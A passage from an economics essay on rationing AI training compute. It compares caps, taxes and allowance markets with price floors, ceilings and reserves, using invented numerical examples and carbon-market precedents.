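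In a separate invented example, three developers use 10, 30 and 60 units of compute without regulation. Each developer's last unit is worth nothing to it, and each further unit it gives up is worth $1 million more than the one before. The regulator knows only that harm per unit averages $5 million across the three. Following Kang's reasoning, it would set a ceiling of 45 units per developer, which the table compares with a uniform tax of $5 million a unit.

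| Who causes the harm | No limit | Ceiling of 45 units each | Tax of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest developer, at $15 million a unit | $900 million | $788 million | $863 million |
| All three, at $5 million a unit | $500 million | $538 million | $463 million |
| Only the smallest developer, at $15 million a unit | $150 million | $263 million | $113 million |

Each amount is the total harm plus the value that developers give up. The ceiling is best in the top row, which is the worst case, and the tax is best in the other two rows.

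If the regulator knows that the keenest users tend to do less harm per unit, it can rule out the top row. The worst remaining case is then the middle row, and Kang shows that the best policy is a uniform tax equal to the average harm. The ceiling is still best if the regulator knows that the keenest users tend to do more harm, or if it doesn't know either way. Supporters of the tax therefore need to show that the keenest users tend to do less harm per unit.

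They may struggle to show this for training compute. The developer planning the largest run is likely to bid the most and may also be the first to reach a dangerous capability. But rich developers may spend more on safety, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Trading would defeat Kang's ceiling, because the largest developer could buy enough allowances to keep using 60 units. When the highest bidders are also the most dangerous developers, an allowance market moves compute to them. The result therefore supports a non-tradable limit on each developer or model, but it doesn't justify relying on a tradable cap alone.

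The ceiling provides the guarantee, but in the middle row it is worse than no regulation at all. A regulator who thinks the worst case is unlikely, and can defend that belief, should prefer the tax.

The theorem also allows all the harm to come from a tiny group of users, with no limit on the harm per unit. If the regulator knows the largest possible harm per unit, a schedule with two rates does better. Kang proves this for products that benefit others. For harmful products, the same reasoning gives a low charge per unit up to some amount and, above that amount, a charge equal to the largest possible harm per unit. If that harm is $10 billion, the higher charge again works as a ceiling.

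### Not knowing when compute is dangerous

In an appendix, Kang applies the same method to an entire industry, which is closer to Weitzman's problem. Each unit of pollution does the same harm however much the industry emits, which would normally favor a tax. But the regulator doesn't know whether the harm tends to be high when cutting pollution is expensive. The policy with the best worst case is a fixed total, which the regulator could divide into tradable allowances.

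In the main invented example, harm averages $50 million a unit, however much compute is used. If harm and value are unrelated, the $50 million tax does $200 million better than a cap of 100 units. But suppose a unit does $100 million of harm after a good shock and none after a bad one. The tax then lets developers use 20 extra units when they are dangerous, and it does $800 million worse than the cap. If the harm instead comes after a bad shock, the tax does $1.2 billion better. Expected harm under the cap is $5 billion in all three cases.

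If the regulator knew that compute was most dangerous when it was least valuable, a uniform tax would again be best. Discoveries that raise both danger and demand make it more likely that compute is most dangerous when it is most valuable. Kang warns that the result is meant for a regulator with little information who wants to maximize the worst-case outcome. A regulator with a reasonable estimate of the correlation between danger and value can do better on average by using it.

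### A limit on speed

A regulator can also learn about the danger while a limit is in force. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a developer that increases the scale of a technology over time and can't reduce it again. The technology is either good, so society gains from a larger scale, or bad, so society loses. The developer and the regulator start with the same beliefs about which it is. Information arrives both as the scale increases and as time passes, and the developer always knows at least as much as the regulator. The developer takes more risks than society would like because it bears too little of the losses or captures too much of the gains.

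Suppose, again hypothetically, that the next increase in scale would bring $100 billion if the technology is good and cost $1,000 billion if it is bad, and that the chance it is bad is 10 percent. Going ahead now means an expected loss of $10 billion. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is good, and the delay costs 5 percent of the gains, waiting is worth $85.5 billion. A developer that bears only 1 percent of the losses expects $89 billion from going ahead now, so it won't wait.

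The regulator could tax the developer, reward it, or forbid some increases in scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which sets a maximum scale for each date and charges nothing below it. The maximum is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the project itself with the information it has so far. The maximum rises when the evidence is reassuring and stays where it is when the evidence is bad.

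Their first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the developer might learn and however much risk it will take. If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than running the project itself, and the speed limit achieves the same result. If the developer knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit, which can only help society, because news that worries such a risk-tolerant developer should worry society even more. In the example, the developer would abandon the increase only if the chance of a bad technology were above 91 percent, whereas society should abandon it above 9 percent.

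The second theorem is about whether the regulator will want to keep to its own rule. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point at which a different rule for the remaining time would do at least as well in every case and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also has the best worst case. If a rule set the same limit but also rewarded developers for reaching it, the regulator would later want to drop the reward so that a developer with bad news could stop early. The speed limit doesn't depend on a promised reward, so the regulator doesn't have to bind itself in advance.

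These results depend on strong assumptions. There is only one developer, so it has no rival to race against or learn from. The regulator can observe the scale and enforce an absolute limit. The developer also shares society's initial beliefs and its view of which outcomes are good, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues treat disagreement about the danger as the central problem.

The assumption that scale can't be reduced fits a limit on the largest training run better than a yearly cap on total compute. Developers can use less compute next year than this year, but nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread. Even with a fixed FLOP limit on runs, the technology would keep changing because algorithms keep improving.

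Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cases where a bad technology may become good while society waits, for example because of safety research, and both theorems still hold. They leave open where the limit should be. They also think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people learned a lot from continued scaling and it caused no significant harm.

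### What the regulator has to know

Each rule spares the regulator from having to know something, but asks for other information in return.

| Rule | What the regulator must know | What it doesn't need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzman's best single tax or cap | The harm and value curves, the size of the shocks and their correlation | Which developer has the best projects |
| Kaplow and Shavell's schedule | Expected harm at every amount of compute, and any correlation with value | What compute is worth, if harm and value are unrelated |
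| Guerreiro and colleagues' testing and approval | Expected harm, the value to users and how much a test reveals | What developers believe about the danger |
| Kang's ceiling on each user | Average harm per unit and the demand for compute | Who causes the harm |
| Kang's uniform tax | Average harm per unit, and that the keenest users tend to do less harm | The demand for compute |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit | The chance of danger, the gains and losses at each scale and what later evidence might show | What the developer has learned and how much risk it will take |

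Every rule in the table requires an estimate of the harm. Kang's worst case allows for uncertainty about who causes the harm, or when, but assumes the average harm is known. He points out that epidemiologists can estimate a vaccine's average benefit from data on whole populations. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI.

An error in the estimate of average harm affects the rules differently. If the regulator in the three-developer example puts average harm at $1 million a unit instead of $10 million, Kang's ceiling rises from 30 units to 57. Under Kaplow and Shavell's schedule, the same error makes every charge a tenth of what it should be. A $1 billion charge would still stop developers where the correct charge is $10 billion, but a $10 million charge would stop very little where the correct charge is $100 million.

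Kaplow and Shavell count it as an advantage that their schedule depends only on the harm. That works for pollution, where scientists can measure the damage and firms know their own costs best. It works less well for training compute, because the harm is what the regulator knows least about.

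## Building an allowance market with a price floor and a price ceiling

A regulator that doubts its own estimate of the harm can combine features of a tax and a cap. It can cap total training compute, auction tradable allowances, and keep their price between a floor and a ceiling. In an ordinary year, the cap determines how much compute developers use. If compute turns out to be worth much more or less than expected, the price stops at the ceiling or the floor, and the amount of compute changes instead.

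Roberts and Spence (1976) described a hybrid of this kind in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution licenses. A firm that pollutes more than its licenses allow pays a set charge for each extra unit, and a firm with unused licenses receives a smaller set payment for each one. No firm will pay more for a license than the charge it avoids, or sell one for less than the payment, so the license price stays between the two.

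*Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) interprets the hybrid as a rising schedule of charges in which firms can trade the portions they don't use. Without trade, a large polluter and a small one on the same schedule would pay different rates for their last unit of pollution, so the cuts wouldn't happen where they cost least. But trade takes more administration, and Kennedy and colleagues note that the best settings have an exact formula only under very special conditions.

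### Why the hybrid can match either instrument

A pure cap and a pure tax are both extreme cases of the hybrid. The hybrid is an ordinary cap if it has no floor and the ceiling is too high for the price ever to reach. It works like a tax if there are so few allowances that developers always need to buy more at the ceiling price. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, concludes that a well-chosen hybrid should always do at least as well as either instrument alone.

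He tested a hybrid with a ceiling but no floor in a model of the world economy and climate. The best tax brought a net gain of $337 billion, the best permit system $69 billion, and the best hybrid only about $2 billion more than the tax. The yearly damage curve for carbon is nearly flat in that model, so a tax was already close to ideal.

The ceiling mattered much more when the cap was badly chosen. Pizer examined a cap at the 1990 level of emissions, which was far stricter than the best cap in his model.

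| Price ceiling ($ per ton of carbon) | Expected net gain from the 1990 cap ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | −3,359 |
| 100 | −287 |
| 50 | 146 |
| 20 | 272 |
| 5 | 181 |

In 2010, the first year of the simulated policy, there was barely a one-in-four chance that anyone would buy extra permits at the $100 ceiling. The ceiling still removed more than nine-tenths of the expected loss, because most of that loss came from cases where emissions grew quickly and the cap became extremely expensive. The extra carbon did little additional damage in those cases, but the same may not be true of extra compute if it could cause a catastrophe.

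Pizer also gives a reason to fix the ceiling in advance. If a strict cap became very expensive, governments would probably relax it. Firms that expected this could make compliance look costly, for example by putting off research or keeping old plants running. A ceiling would remove this incentive, because firms could buy extra permits at a known price whatever they claimed about their costs. AI developers would be similarly tempted under a cap they expected the government to abandon.

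### One auction at three levels of demand

In the invented example, the regulator caps the year's training compute at 100 units. The floor is a reserve price of $40 million, below which the regulator refuses bids, and the ceiling is $60 million. Developers bid by stating how many allowances they would buy at each price. The regulator fills the highest bids first and stops when it runs out of allowances or acceptable bids. Every winner pays the price of the lowest winning bid. If this price would exceed $60 million, the regulator sells extra allowances at $60 million.

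As before, one more unit at 100 units is worth $30 million after a bad shock and $70 million after a good one, and this value falls by $1 million with each additional unit. The table adds a case with no shock, in which one more unit at 100 units is worth $50 million.

| | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price under the cap alone | $30 million | $50 million | $70 million |
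| Compute under the cap alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Price with the floor and an unlimited ceiling | $40 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| Compute with the floor and an unlimited ceiling | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Price with the floor and a reserve of 5 units | $40 million | $50 million | $65 million |
| Compute with the floor and a reserve of 5 units | 90 | 100 | 105 |
| Compute under a $50 million tax | 80 | 100 | 120 |

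When demand is low, ten allowances go unsold at $40 million and developers use 90 units. When demand is high, a regulator that sells unlimited allowances at the ceiling price sells ten extra and collects another $600 million. Both the price and the amount of compute now respond to demand, but the price varies half as much as under the cap alone, and compute varies half as much as under the tax.

Developers want ten extra allowances at $60 million, so if the reserve holds only five, the regulator would have to ration them. Anyone who got one could resell it for $65 million. The regulator can keep that profit for the public by auctioning the reserve too, with a minimum bid of $60 million.

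A reserve price supports the floor only if the regulator sells enough of the allowances. Suppose it gives 95 of the 100 to developers and auctions five. When demand is low, the regulator can withhold all five, but 95 remain in the market and the price falls to $35 million, below the $40 million floor. The regulator could instead promise to buy back allowances at the floor price. If developers already held all 100, it would have to buy ten of them for $400 million.

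The regulator must also decide what to do with unsold allowances. If it cancels them, the floor reduces total compute, but if it offers them again the following year, the floor may only postpone their use. In *Managing Allowance Prices in a Cap-and-Trade Program*, the US Congressional Budget Office similarly expected that a floor would tend to raise prices in the near term but probably wouldn't reduce emissions over the life of a program that let firms save allowances for later.

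In the high-demand case, one developer could buy all ten extra allowances and use them on a single training run, so the separate limit on each model would have to apply to the extra allowances too.

### How far apart to set the bounds

In the invented example, the $40 million floor and $60 million ceiling are exactly right if marginal damage rises by $1 million with each unit, as fast as marginal value falls. If damage rises by $4 million a unit, the ideal response to a good shock is 104 units, not 110. Developers choose 104 units at a price of $66 million, so that is the best ceiling. Any ceiling below $62 million would do worse than no ceiling, because compute would exceed the ideal by more than the cap alone would keep it below the ideal.

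The regulator should generally set the bounds further apart when damage is steeper. The next table shows the best bounds around a cap of 100 units when shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million. Losses are averages compared with the ideal.

| | Damage rises gently ($0.25 million a unit) | Damage rises steeply ($4 million a unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Best floor | $46 million | $17 million |
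| Best ceiling | $54 million | $83 million |
| Chance that the price reaches a bound in a year | 85% | 10% |
| Loss under the best hybrid | $3 million | $31 million |
| Loss under the best tax | $10 million | $640 million |
| Loss under the best cap | $160 million | $40 million |

The best hybrid is nearly a tax when marginal damage rises slowly, with the price at its floor or ceiling in most years. If marginal damage rises steeply, the best hybrid is nearly a cap, and the price reaches the floor or ceiling in about one year in ten. In both cases the hybrid is only a little better than the better of the two pure instruments. The $2 billion gain over the tax that Pizer found fits this pattern.

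The hybrid is more useful as protection against choosing the wrong instrument, but only if its bounds are far enough apart. If the regulator sets the narrow bounds from the first column and damage is steep, the loss is about $440 million, eleven times the loss under a plain cap. If it sets the wide bounds and damage is gentle, the loss is about $130 million, still less than under a plain cap. For a regulator who thinks the two cases are equally likely, the expected loss is about $80 million with the wide bounds, $100 million with a cap, $220 million with the narrow bounds and $325 million with a tax.

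The price floor and ceiling should also be further apart if value and danger are positively correlated, because a high price is then partly a sign of greater danger. With gentle damage and only the two original shocks, the best floor is $46 million and the best ceiling is $54 million. If harm is equally uncertain and has a correlation of 0.5 with value, they become $38 million and $62 million.

### Unlimited sales or a limited reserve

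*Soft and hard price collars in a cap-and-trade system* (Fell, Burtraw and colleagues, 2012) compares the two kinds of ceiling for carbon. Under a hard collar, the regulator sells unlimited allowances at the ceiling price, while under a soft collar it sells only a limited reserve. Under both, it withdraws allowances when the price falls to the floor. The model covers many years and includes uncertainty about both the cost of cutting emissions and how much firms would emit without a limit.

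A larger reserve always lowers the expected cost of compliance, but each addition saves less than the one before. Fell and colleagues find that a modest reserve achieves most of the savings and rules out the possibility that emissions "could spiral out of control".

The savings diminish because each extra allowance in the auction is worth less than the one before. When demand is high, the first extra allowance is worth nearly $70 million to a developer, or $10 million more than the ceiling price, while the tenth is worth hardly more than the ceiling price. The first five therefore provide three-quarters of the gain that developers would get from all ten.

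The two ceilings differ much more when a shock is far larger than the regulator expected. If compute were worth $60 million a unit more than expected, selling unlimited allowances at $60 million each would let developers use 150 units. With a reserve of five allowances, they would use 105 units, and the price would rise to $105 million. A limited reserve keeps compute within a known total, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum price.

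Resources for the Future's *Soft and Hard Price Collars in a Cap-and-Trade System*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, describes the main exception. The model lets firms use offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made abroad. An economic boom may make domestic cuts more expensive and offsets scarcer at the same time. If such shocks also last a long time, a hard collar can be considerably cheaper than a soft one. In most plausible cases, though, the hard collar's additional savings were fairly small.

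Shocks to the value of compute may well be long-lasting too. Suppose the $20 million good shock in the invented example were permanent, and the regulator had set aside 20 extra allowances to last several years. Developers would buy ten a year at $60 million, so the reserve would be empty after two years. The price would then rise to $70 million and stay there. A regulator that wants the reserve to last has to limit annual sales from it.

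Without a floor, a price ceiling makes it more expensive to reach the same average compute use. Fell and Morgenstern (2009), in *Alternative Approaches to Cost Containment in a Cap-and-Trade System*, compared policies with the same expected total emissions and found that a collar, which has both a floor and a ceiling, costs less than a ceiling alone. Suppose the three levels of demand in the auction are equally likely. With both bounds, developers use 90, 100 and 110 units, an average of 100. With only the ceiling, the regulator must lower the cap to 95 units to get the same average, and developers use 95, 95 and 110.

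The floor is worth $25 million a year in this example because it moves five units from low-demand years, when each is worth between $35 million and $40 million, to middle years, when each is worth between $50 million and $55 million. In *Collaring price volatility in a carbon offset market*, Fell estimates a similar kind of saving for carbon. An ordinary trading program as strict as the US climate bills of the time might cost about 15 percent more a year than a collar with the same expected emissions cuts.

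### Saved allowances and penalties

Most carbon markets let firms bank allowances, meaning save them for later years. Banking evens out the price over time and so weakens a yearly cap. Suppose developers in the invented example have a bad year and know that a good one will follow. Under a cap of 100 units a year, they use 80 units in the first year, save 20 allowances, and use 120 units in the second. The allowance price is $50 million in both years (ignoring interest). A $50 million tax would have the same result.

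Banking, or saving unused allowances for later years, is harmless if only the total compute over several years matters. If damage rises steeply with the compute used in each year, banking removes the advantage that led the regulator to choose a cap. The floor and ceiling don't prevent this when the price stays between them both in the year developers save allowances and in the year they use them. A regulator worried about compute in any one year should let allowances expire or strictly limit how many a developer can carry over.

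Banking is riskier if the regulator sells unlimited extra allowances at the ceiling price. Developers who expect a tighter cap next year could buy them at this year's price and save them. The regulator can prevent this by making the extra allowances valid only in the year of sale.

The penalty for training without an allowance has to be higher than the price of one, or developers will pay the penalty and train anyway. If the regulator sells unlimited allowances at a ceiling price of $60 million a unit and enforcement is perfect, a fine slightly above $60 million a unit is enough, because developers can always buy an allowance instead. If inspectors detect only half of the unlicensed compute, the fine has to exceed $120 million a unit.

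If the reserve is limited, a fixed fine can become an unintended second price ceiling. In the case where the price reaches $105 million, suppose the fine is $80 million a unit, detection is certain, and a developer that pays has no further obligation. Developers would then use 130 units, covering 105 with allowances and paying the fine on the other 25. Compute would exceed the cap and the reserve together by almost a quarter.

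The regulator could make developers who exceed their allowances pay a fine and also surrender the missing allowances the following year. This restores the total over two years, which is enough for a pollutant that builds up slowly, but not if one oversized training run can cause a catastrophe. For training compute, the better safeguard is to require allowances before a run begins and to make the data center's operator liable if it starts a run without them.

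### Two proposals for AI

Neither of the more detailed proposals for rationing AI compute uses a price floor or a price ceiling. Calero's plan has no trading, so it has no allowance price to limit. It taxes the research compute that a company uses between a threshold, set to spare small companies, and the company's cap. The tax rate rises with each further unit.

A separate invented example shows how the tax and the cap interact. A company may use up to 60 units of research compute. The first 40 units are untaxed, and the tax rate then rises by $2 million with each unit. At 55 units, one more unit is worth $30 million to the company, and that value falls by $1 million with each further unit. The company stops at 55 units because the tax rate there is also $30 million. If a discovery makes every unit worth $9 million more, the company uses 58. If every unit is instead worth $30 million more,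 the company would use 65, but the cap limits it to 60.

The tax therefore works a little like a price floor, since it leads developers to use less compute even when they are below the cap. Nothing works like a price ceiling, because Calero relies on the caps to prevent sudden, catastrophic harms.

He sees the tax as a release valve, because companies can use more compute as it becomes more valuable to them. But he acknowledges that the tax restrains them less and less as this happens. In the example, once every unit is worth at least $15 million more than it was at first, the company is at its cap, and the tax only collects money. A regulator who wants the tax to keep limiting compute use has to raise the rate or move the schedule.

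Calero's plan does allow one exception to the cap. A company can get a higher limit on research compute if the regulator approves its safety case, an evidence-backed argument that it can manage faster progress. The company earns the extra compute through safety work instead of buying it. Unlike a price ceiling, this exception doesn't take effect automatically when demand is high. It depends on the regulator's ability to tell a good safety case from a bad one. If every company earned a 10 percent increase, total compute could rise by 10 percent.

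Without trading, some value is lost. If one company would pay $55 million for another unit and its rival would pay $20 million, moving a unit from the rival to the first company would create $35 million of value. Calero accepts this loss because he doesn't think the two companies' compute is equally dangerous. Kang's worst-case argument for a ceiling on each user supports Calero's position, as long as nobody knows whether the highest bidders are also the most dangerous.

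Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a market in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, but for a different purpose. They want to reward efficiency, reduce data center emissions and help small companies compete with large ones. Their allowances cover only inference for customers. They reject a blanket cap on development compute because they think it would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research.

Each year, the government would give free allowances to companies above a certain size, which could trade or bank them. The number of allowances a company receives would be its output multiplied by a benchmark and an adjustment factor. Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the amount of power it should need for each one. The government could raise the adjustment factor to reward clean energy or lower it to punish earlier violations.

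Suppose a company performs 100 units of inference, its adjustment factor is 1, and it needs a fifth less power per operation than the benchmark. Its allowances cover 125 units at its own efficiency, so it can expand or sell the surplus. If it expands to 125 units and the benchmark stays the same, next year's allowances are a quarter higher, because allowances rise with the amount a company computes.

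The formula limits the power used per operation but not the number of operations. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and they say this will reduce the total amount of compute. But if the benchmark and a company's own power use per operation both fall by a fifth, its allowances cover the same number of operations as before. A government that applied the formula to training would reward developers for the activity it wanted to limit.

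They also offer a proof that companies use less compute under their system. Each company chooses an amount of compute x to maximize −x^(−k) − ax. The first term represents the model's errors, which shrink as compute grows, k sets how fast they shrink, and a is the cost of each operation. Without allowances, the company uses

(k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If allowances trade at a price b per operation, it uses

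(k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

which is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, compute falls from 10 to 5.

The number of allowances doesn't appear in the second formula. A company that receives ten allowances uses five and sells five, while one that receives two buys three more and also uses five. The model treats the price as given, so the proof shows only that companies use less compute when each operation costs more, as they would under a tax.

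In a real market, the price depends on the number of allowances. If every company in this example received ten, all would try to sell five and none would buy. The price would fall to zero, and every company would go back to using ten. The price reaches 0.03 only if companies receive five allowances on average, or if the government promises to buy the surplus at that price.

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal has no price floor. It has no ceiling either, since they define cap-and-trade as a system in which nobody can ever create new allowances. The government would give all the allowances away, so it couldn't support the price by refusing low bids at an auction. Bornstein and Bedi choose free allowances so that companies don't move abroad to avoid buying them. A regulator who shares that worry could give away most of the allowances and auction enough of the rest to maintain a price floor.

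### Floors and reserves in carbon markets

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the joint carbon market of the northeastern US states, relied on its price floor soon after it began. Resources for the Future (2017) reports that the auction price stayed at or very near the floor from the fifth auction, in September 2009, until the states completed a review of the program in 2013.

Complying with the cap cost less than the states expected in the first three years, so they lowered the cap for later years and retired all the allowances left unsold at earlier auctions. The floor had kept the price from falling further, but the states still had to correct the cap themselves, which took them more than three years after the price first reached the floor. Training compute can grow more than tenfold in that time, so a compute regulator would need to react faster.

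The states also had a limited reserve of extra allowances for when prices were high. By 2017 the floor was $2.15 a ton, according to slides by Burtraw (2017), and the reserve opened at $10, with 10 million tons of allowances a year. Because the reserve opened at more than four times the floor, the price could move a lot before either bound affected supply.

Burtraw's slides describe adding an emissions containment reserve for when prices are moderately low. If the auction price would fall below a set price above the floor, the states hold back up to a fixed number of allowances. Supply then responds to the price gradually, as in an ordinary commodity market. In the invented compute auction, suppose the regulator would hold back up to five allowances to keep the price at $45 million. If demand were $8 million a unit lower than expected, 100 allowances would sell for $42 million each, so the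 regulator would hold back three to raise the price to $45 million.

Several such steps above and below the expected price would bring the market close to Kaplow and Shavell's rising schedule of charges. The regulator would not have to rely on a single floor and a single ceiling, and a developer planning a training run could still see in advance how many allowances the regulator would sell at each price.

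The California Air Resources Board initially considered only soft collars, with a fixed floor and a limited reserve, according to comments on the plan by Schatzki of the consultancy Analysis Group. *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve* notes that the floor had been binding in at least one auction in each of California, Quebec and the northeastern states. The price later rose above the floor in all three markets, so reaching it didn't mean that the market had failed or that allowances would stay cheap.

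The European Union's market had no such floor, and Fell reports that its price varied between zero and $37 a ton. The EU later adopted a reserve that responds to the number of unused allowances in circulation instead of their price. Holt and Shobe (2015), in *Price and Quantity “Collars” for Stabilizing Emissions Allowance Prices*, compared the two approaches in a laboratory market where participants could earn real money. A collar with a reserve price and a soft ceiling increased the total gains to society, but a collar that responded to quantities did not produce a comparable improvement.

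That result supports price bounds for a compute market too, although a laboratory market is much simpler than one with a few large developers racing each other. The early carbon markets suffered from weak demand, but in a compute market, strong demand would probably push the price to the ceiling before weak demand pushed it to the floor.

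## Deciding whether the price ceiling may breach the cap

If demand for training compute keeps growing, the allowance price will eventually reach its ceiling. The regulator must then either sell extra allowances and let developers exceed the cap, or refuse and let the price keep rising. The right choice depends on how much harm each extra unit of compute is likely to do.

### A test for each extra allowance

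A regulator should sell an extra allowance only if the price is at least as high as the expected marginal damage. A developer that pays $70 million for a unit must expect to gain at least that much from it. If the unit adds $55 million of expected harm to others, society gains at least $15 million on average. If it adds $90 million, society loses $20 million on the last unit sold, because that unit is worth only $70 million to its buyer.

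The test follows from Kaplow and Shavell's principle that a developer should pay for the harm it is expected to cause. They suspect that people like quantity limits because limits seem to protect better against a very large harm. They consider this a mistake, because a charge equal to expected harm already includes the large harm, weighted by its probability.

Murray, Newell and Pizer (2009), in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, apply a similar principle to carbon. They would tie the ceiling price to the marginal benefit of cutting emissions, but they expect politicians to settle for a price that is "not too high" for the economy. A price chosen that way would satisfy the principle only by chance.

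The test applies to every extra unit, including the last. In the steep version of the invented example, marginal damage is $50 million at the cap of 100 units and rises by $4 million with each extra unit, so with a ceiling of $70 million, only the first five extra units pass. Suppose shocks to the value of compute follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million. Selling unlimited allowances at $70 million is then $12 million a year worse than the cap alone, while selling at most five at that price is $14 million a year better. The best ceiling without a limit on sales, $83 million, improves on the cap by only $4 million a year. In this example, limiting the number of extra allowances therefore helps more than raising their price.

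If damage keeps rising without bound, no fixed price covers the damage from every unit. The ceiling price would have to rise with each sale, and at a danger threshold it would have to jump beyond anything a developer could pay. The hybrid then works like a plain cap. *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy* (Jacoby and Ellerman, 2002) makes the same exception for carbon, favoring a price unless one year's emissions push the climate over a threshold.

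A price floor passes the test easily because it does not directly add compute. ThinkProgress' *CalEPA Disses Safety Valve* quotes a California advisory committee that made this distinction for carbon, saying that a ceiling "could jeopardize environmental integrity" while a floor would reinforce it. A floor set too high can still block training that is worth more than the harm it does. A floor can also add compute indirectly if the regulator moves unsold allowances into the reserve, an option that Murray and colleagues mention.

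### The break-even loss

In the gentle version of the invented example, which is the most favorable to a price ceiling, marginal damage is $50 million at 100 units and rises by only $0.25 million with each further unit, while marginal value falls by $1 million. Shocks again follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the regulator sells unlimited extra allowances at $70 million each.

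The price reaches the ceiling when the shock exceeds $20 million, which happens in about 16 percent of years. Developers then buy one extra unit for every $1 million by which the shock exceeds $20 million. If they buy x units, society's net gain in millions of dollars is

20x + 0.375x²

The first term comes from the $20 million gap between the ceiling price and marginal damage at the cap. The second comes from the value above $70 million that buyers get from most of the extra units, minus the gradual rise in damage. After a $40 million shock, developers buy 20 extra units and society gains $550 million. Averaged over all years, including those without extra sales, society gains about $45 million a year from the ceiling.

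The example can also include a danger threshold that everyone knows is at 130 units. Developers cross it if the shock exceeds $50 million, which has a probability of 0.6 percent a year. The expected gain divided by this probability is about $7 billion, so the unlimited ceiling is better than no ceiling only if crossing the threshold would cost less than that. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so a loss of $7 billion is equivalent to about 700 deaths.

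For the $10 trillion catastrophe used earlier, the expected loss is about $62 billion a year, over a thousand times the gain. The ceiling would break even only if the chance of crossing the threshold were about one in 224,000 a year, which would require a cap about 69 units below the threshold instead of 30.

Selling only a limited reserve of extra allowances at the ceiling price is a better option than moving the cap so far. The units beyond 130 contribute only $0.7 million of the $45 million gain, because developers rarely buy that many. A reserve of 30 allowances would therefore be better than an unlimited ceiling if crossing the threshold costs more than about $110 million. A reserve of 25 keeps 96 percent of the gain, never crosses the threshold, and leaves a margin of five units for errors in counting compute, but the price rises above $70 million in about 1 percent of years.

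### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The reserve is safe only because the regulator knows that the first 25 extra units stay below the threshold. If the threshold were instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units, each extra unit would add 1 percentage point to the chance of crossing it, so any reserve would carry some risk.

| Extra allowances at $70 million | Expected yearly gain before catastrophe | Yearly chance of crossing a threshold at 130 | Yearly chance of crossing a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 | Break-even loss when the threshold is unknown |
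|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve of 5 | $19 million | 0 | 0.7% | $2.9 billion |
| Reserve of 10 | $31 million | 0 | 1.1% | $2.9 billion |
| Reserve of 25 | $43 million | 0 | 1.6% | $2.7 billion |
| Unlimited | $45 million | 0.6% | 1.7% | $2.7 billion |

A smaller reserve reduces the risk and the gain by nearly the same proportion, so the break-even loss hardly changes. A regulator who fears a loss of $10 trillion should reject all four options.

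The expected-damage test gives the best price for the ceiling, whereas the break-even figure shows only whether a ceiling at $70 million is better than none. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $2.7 billion, each extra unit adds $27 million of expected loss to ordinary damage of just over $50 million. The best unlimited ceiling is then about $79 million, and it gains about $5 million a year. If the loss would be $10 trillion, each extra unit adds $100 billion of expected loss, so a ceiling that passed the test would again work like a plain cap.

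Existing proposals suggest that the uncertainty is far wider than in the example. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. These limits reflect politics and caution as well as estimates of the danger threshold. But if a regulator took that range as its own uncertainty, with every tenfold step equally likely to contain the threshold, there would be a 3 percent chance that the threshold lies between any given limit in the range and a level 25 percent higher.

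A regulator could set the cap well below the lowest plausible threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes a low training limit partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. Selling extra allowances would use up that buffer, so a regulator that wants to be able to sell a reserve should set the cap lower still, so that the cap plus the full reserve stays below the level it considers safe.

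### Fatter tails

All these probabilities depend on how likely very large shocks are. Under a bell curve, a shock of five standard deviations almost never happens. The next table compares the bell curve with a fat-tailed distribution that has the same standard deviation, a Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Far out in the tail of the t distribution, the chance of a shock exceeding a given size falls only about eightfold when that size doubles.

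| | Bell curve | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the price reaches $70 million in a year | 16% | 9% |
| Expected yearly gain from an unlimited ceiling | $45 million | $55 million |
| Yearly chance of crossing a threshold at 130 units | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Break-even loss with the threshold at 130 | $7.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Distance needed between cap and threshold for a $10 trillion loss | 69 units | 660 units |
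| Share of the gain that a reserve of 25 keeps | 96% | 66% |
| Break-even loss with the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 | $2.7 billion | $4.2 billion |

Fat tails have their largest effect on the distance needed between cap and threshold. The regulator can't make an unlimited ceiling safe by leaving a wide margin, because the margin would have to be several times the size of the cap. A reserve still keeps compute from crossing a threshold at 130 units, whatever the shocks, though it gives up more of the gain.

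Fat tails also make the unlimited ceiling look better in two rows. Developers buy extra units less often, but the units they buy are worth much more. This result is fragile because it assumes that value keeps falling in a straight line far beyond any amount of compute developers have used. A regulator also couldn't tell the two distributions apart by watching the market, because the chances of crossing are 0.6 and 1.1 percent a year and it would take centuries of data to distinguish them directly.

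### When a breakthrough pushes the price up

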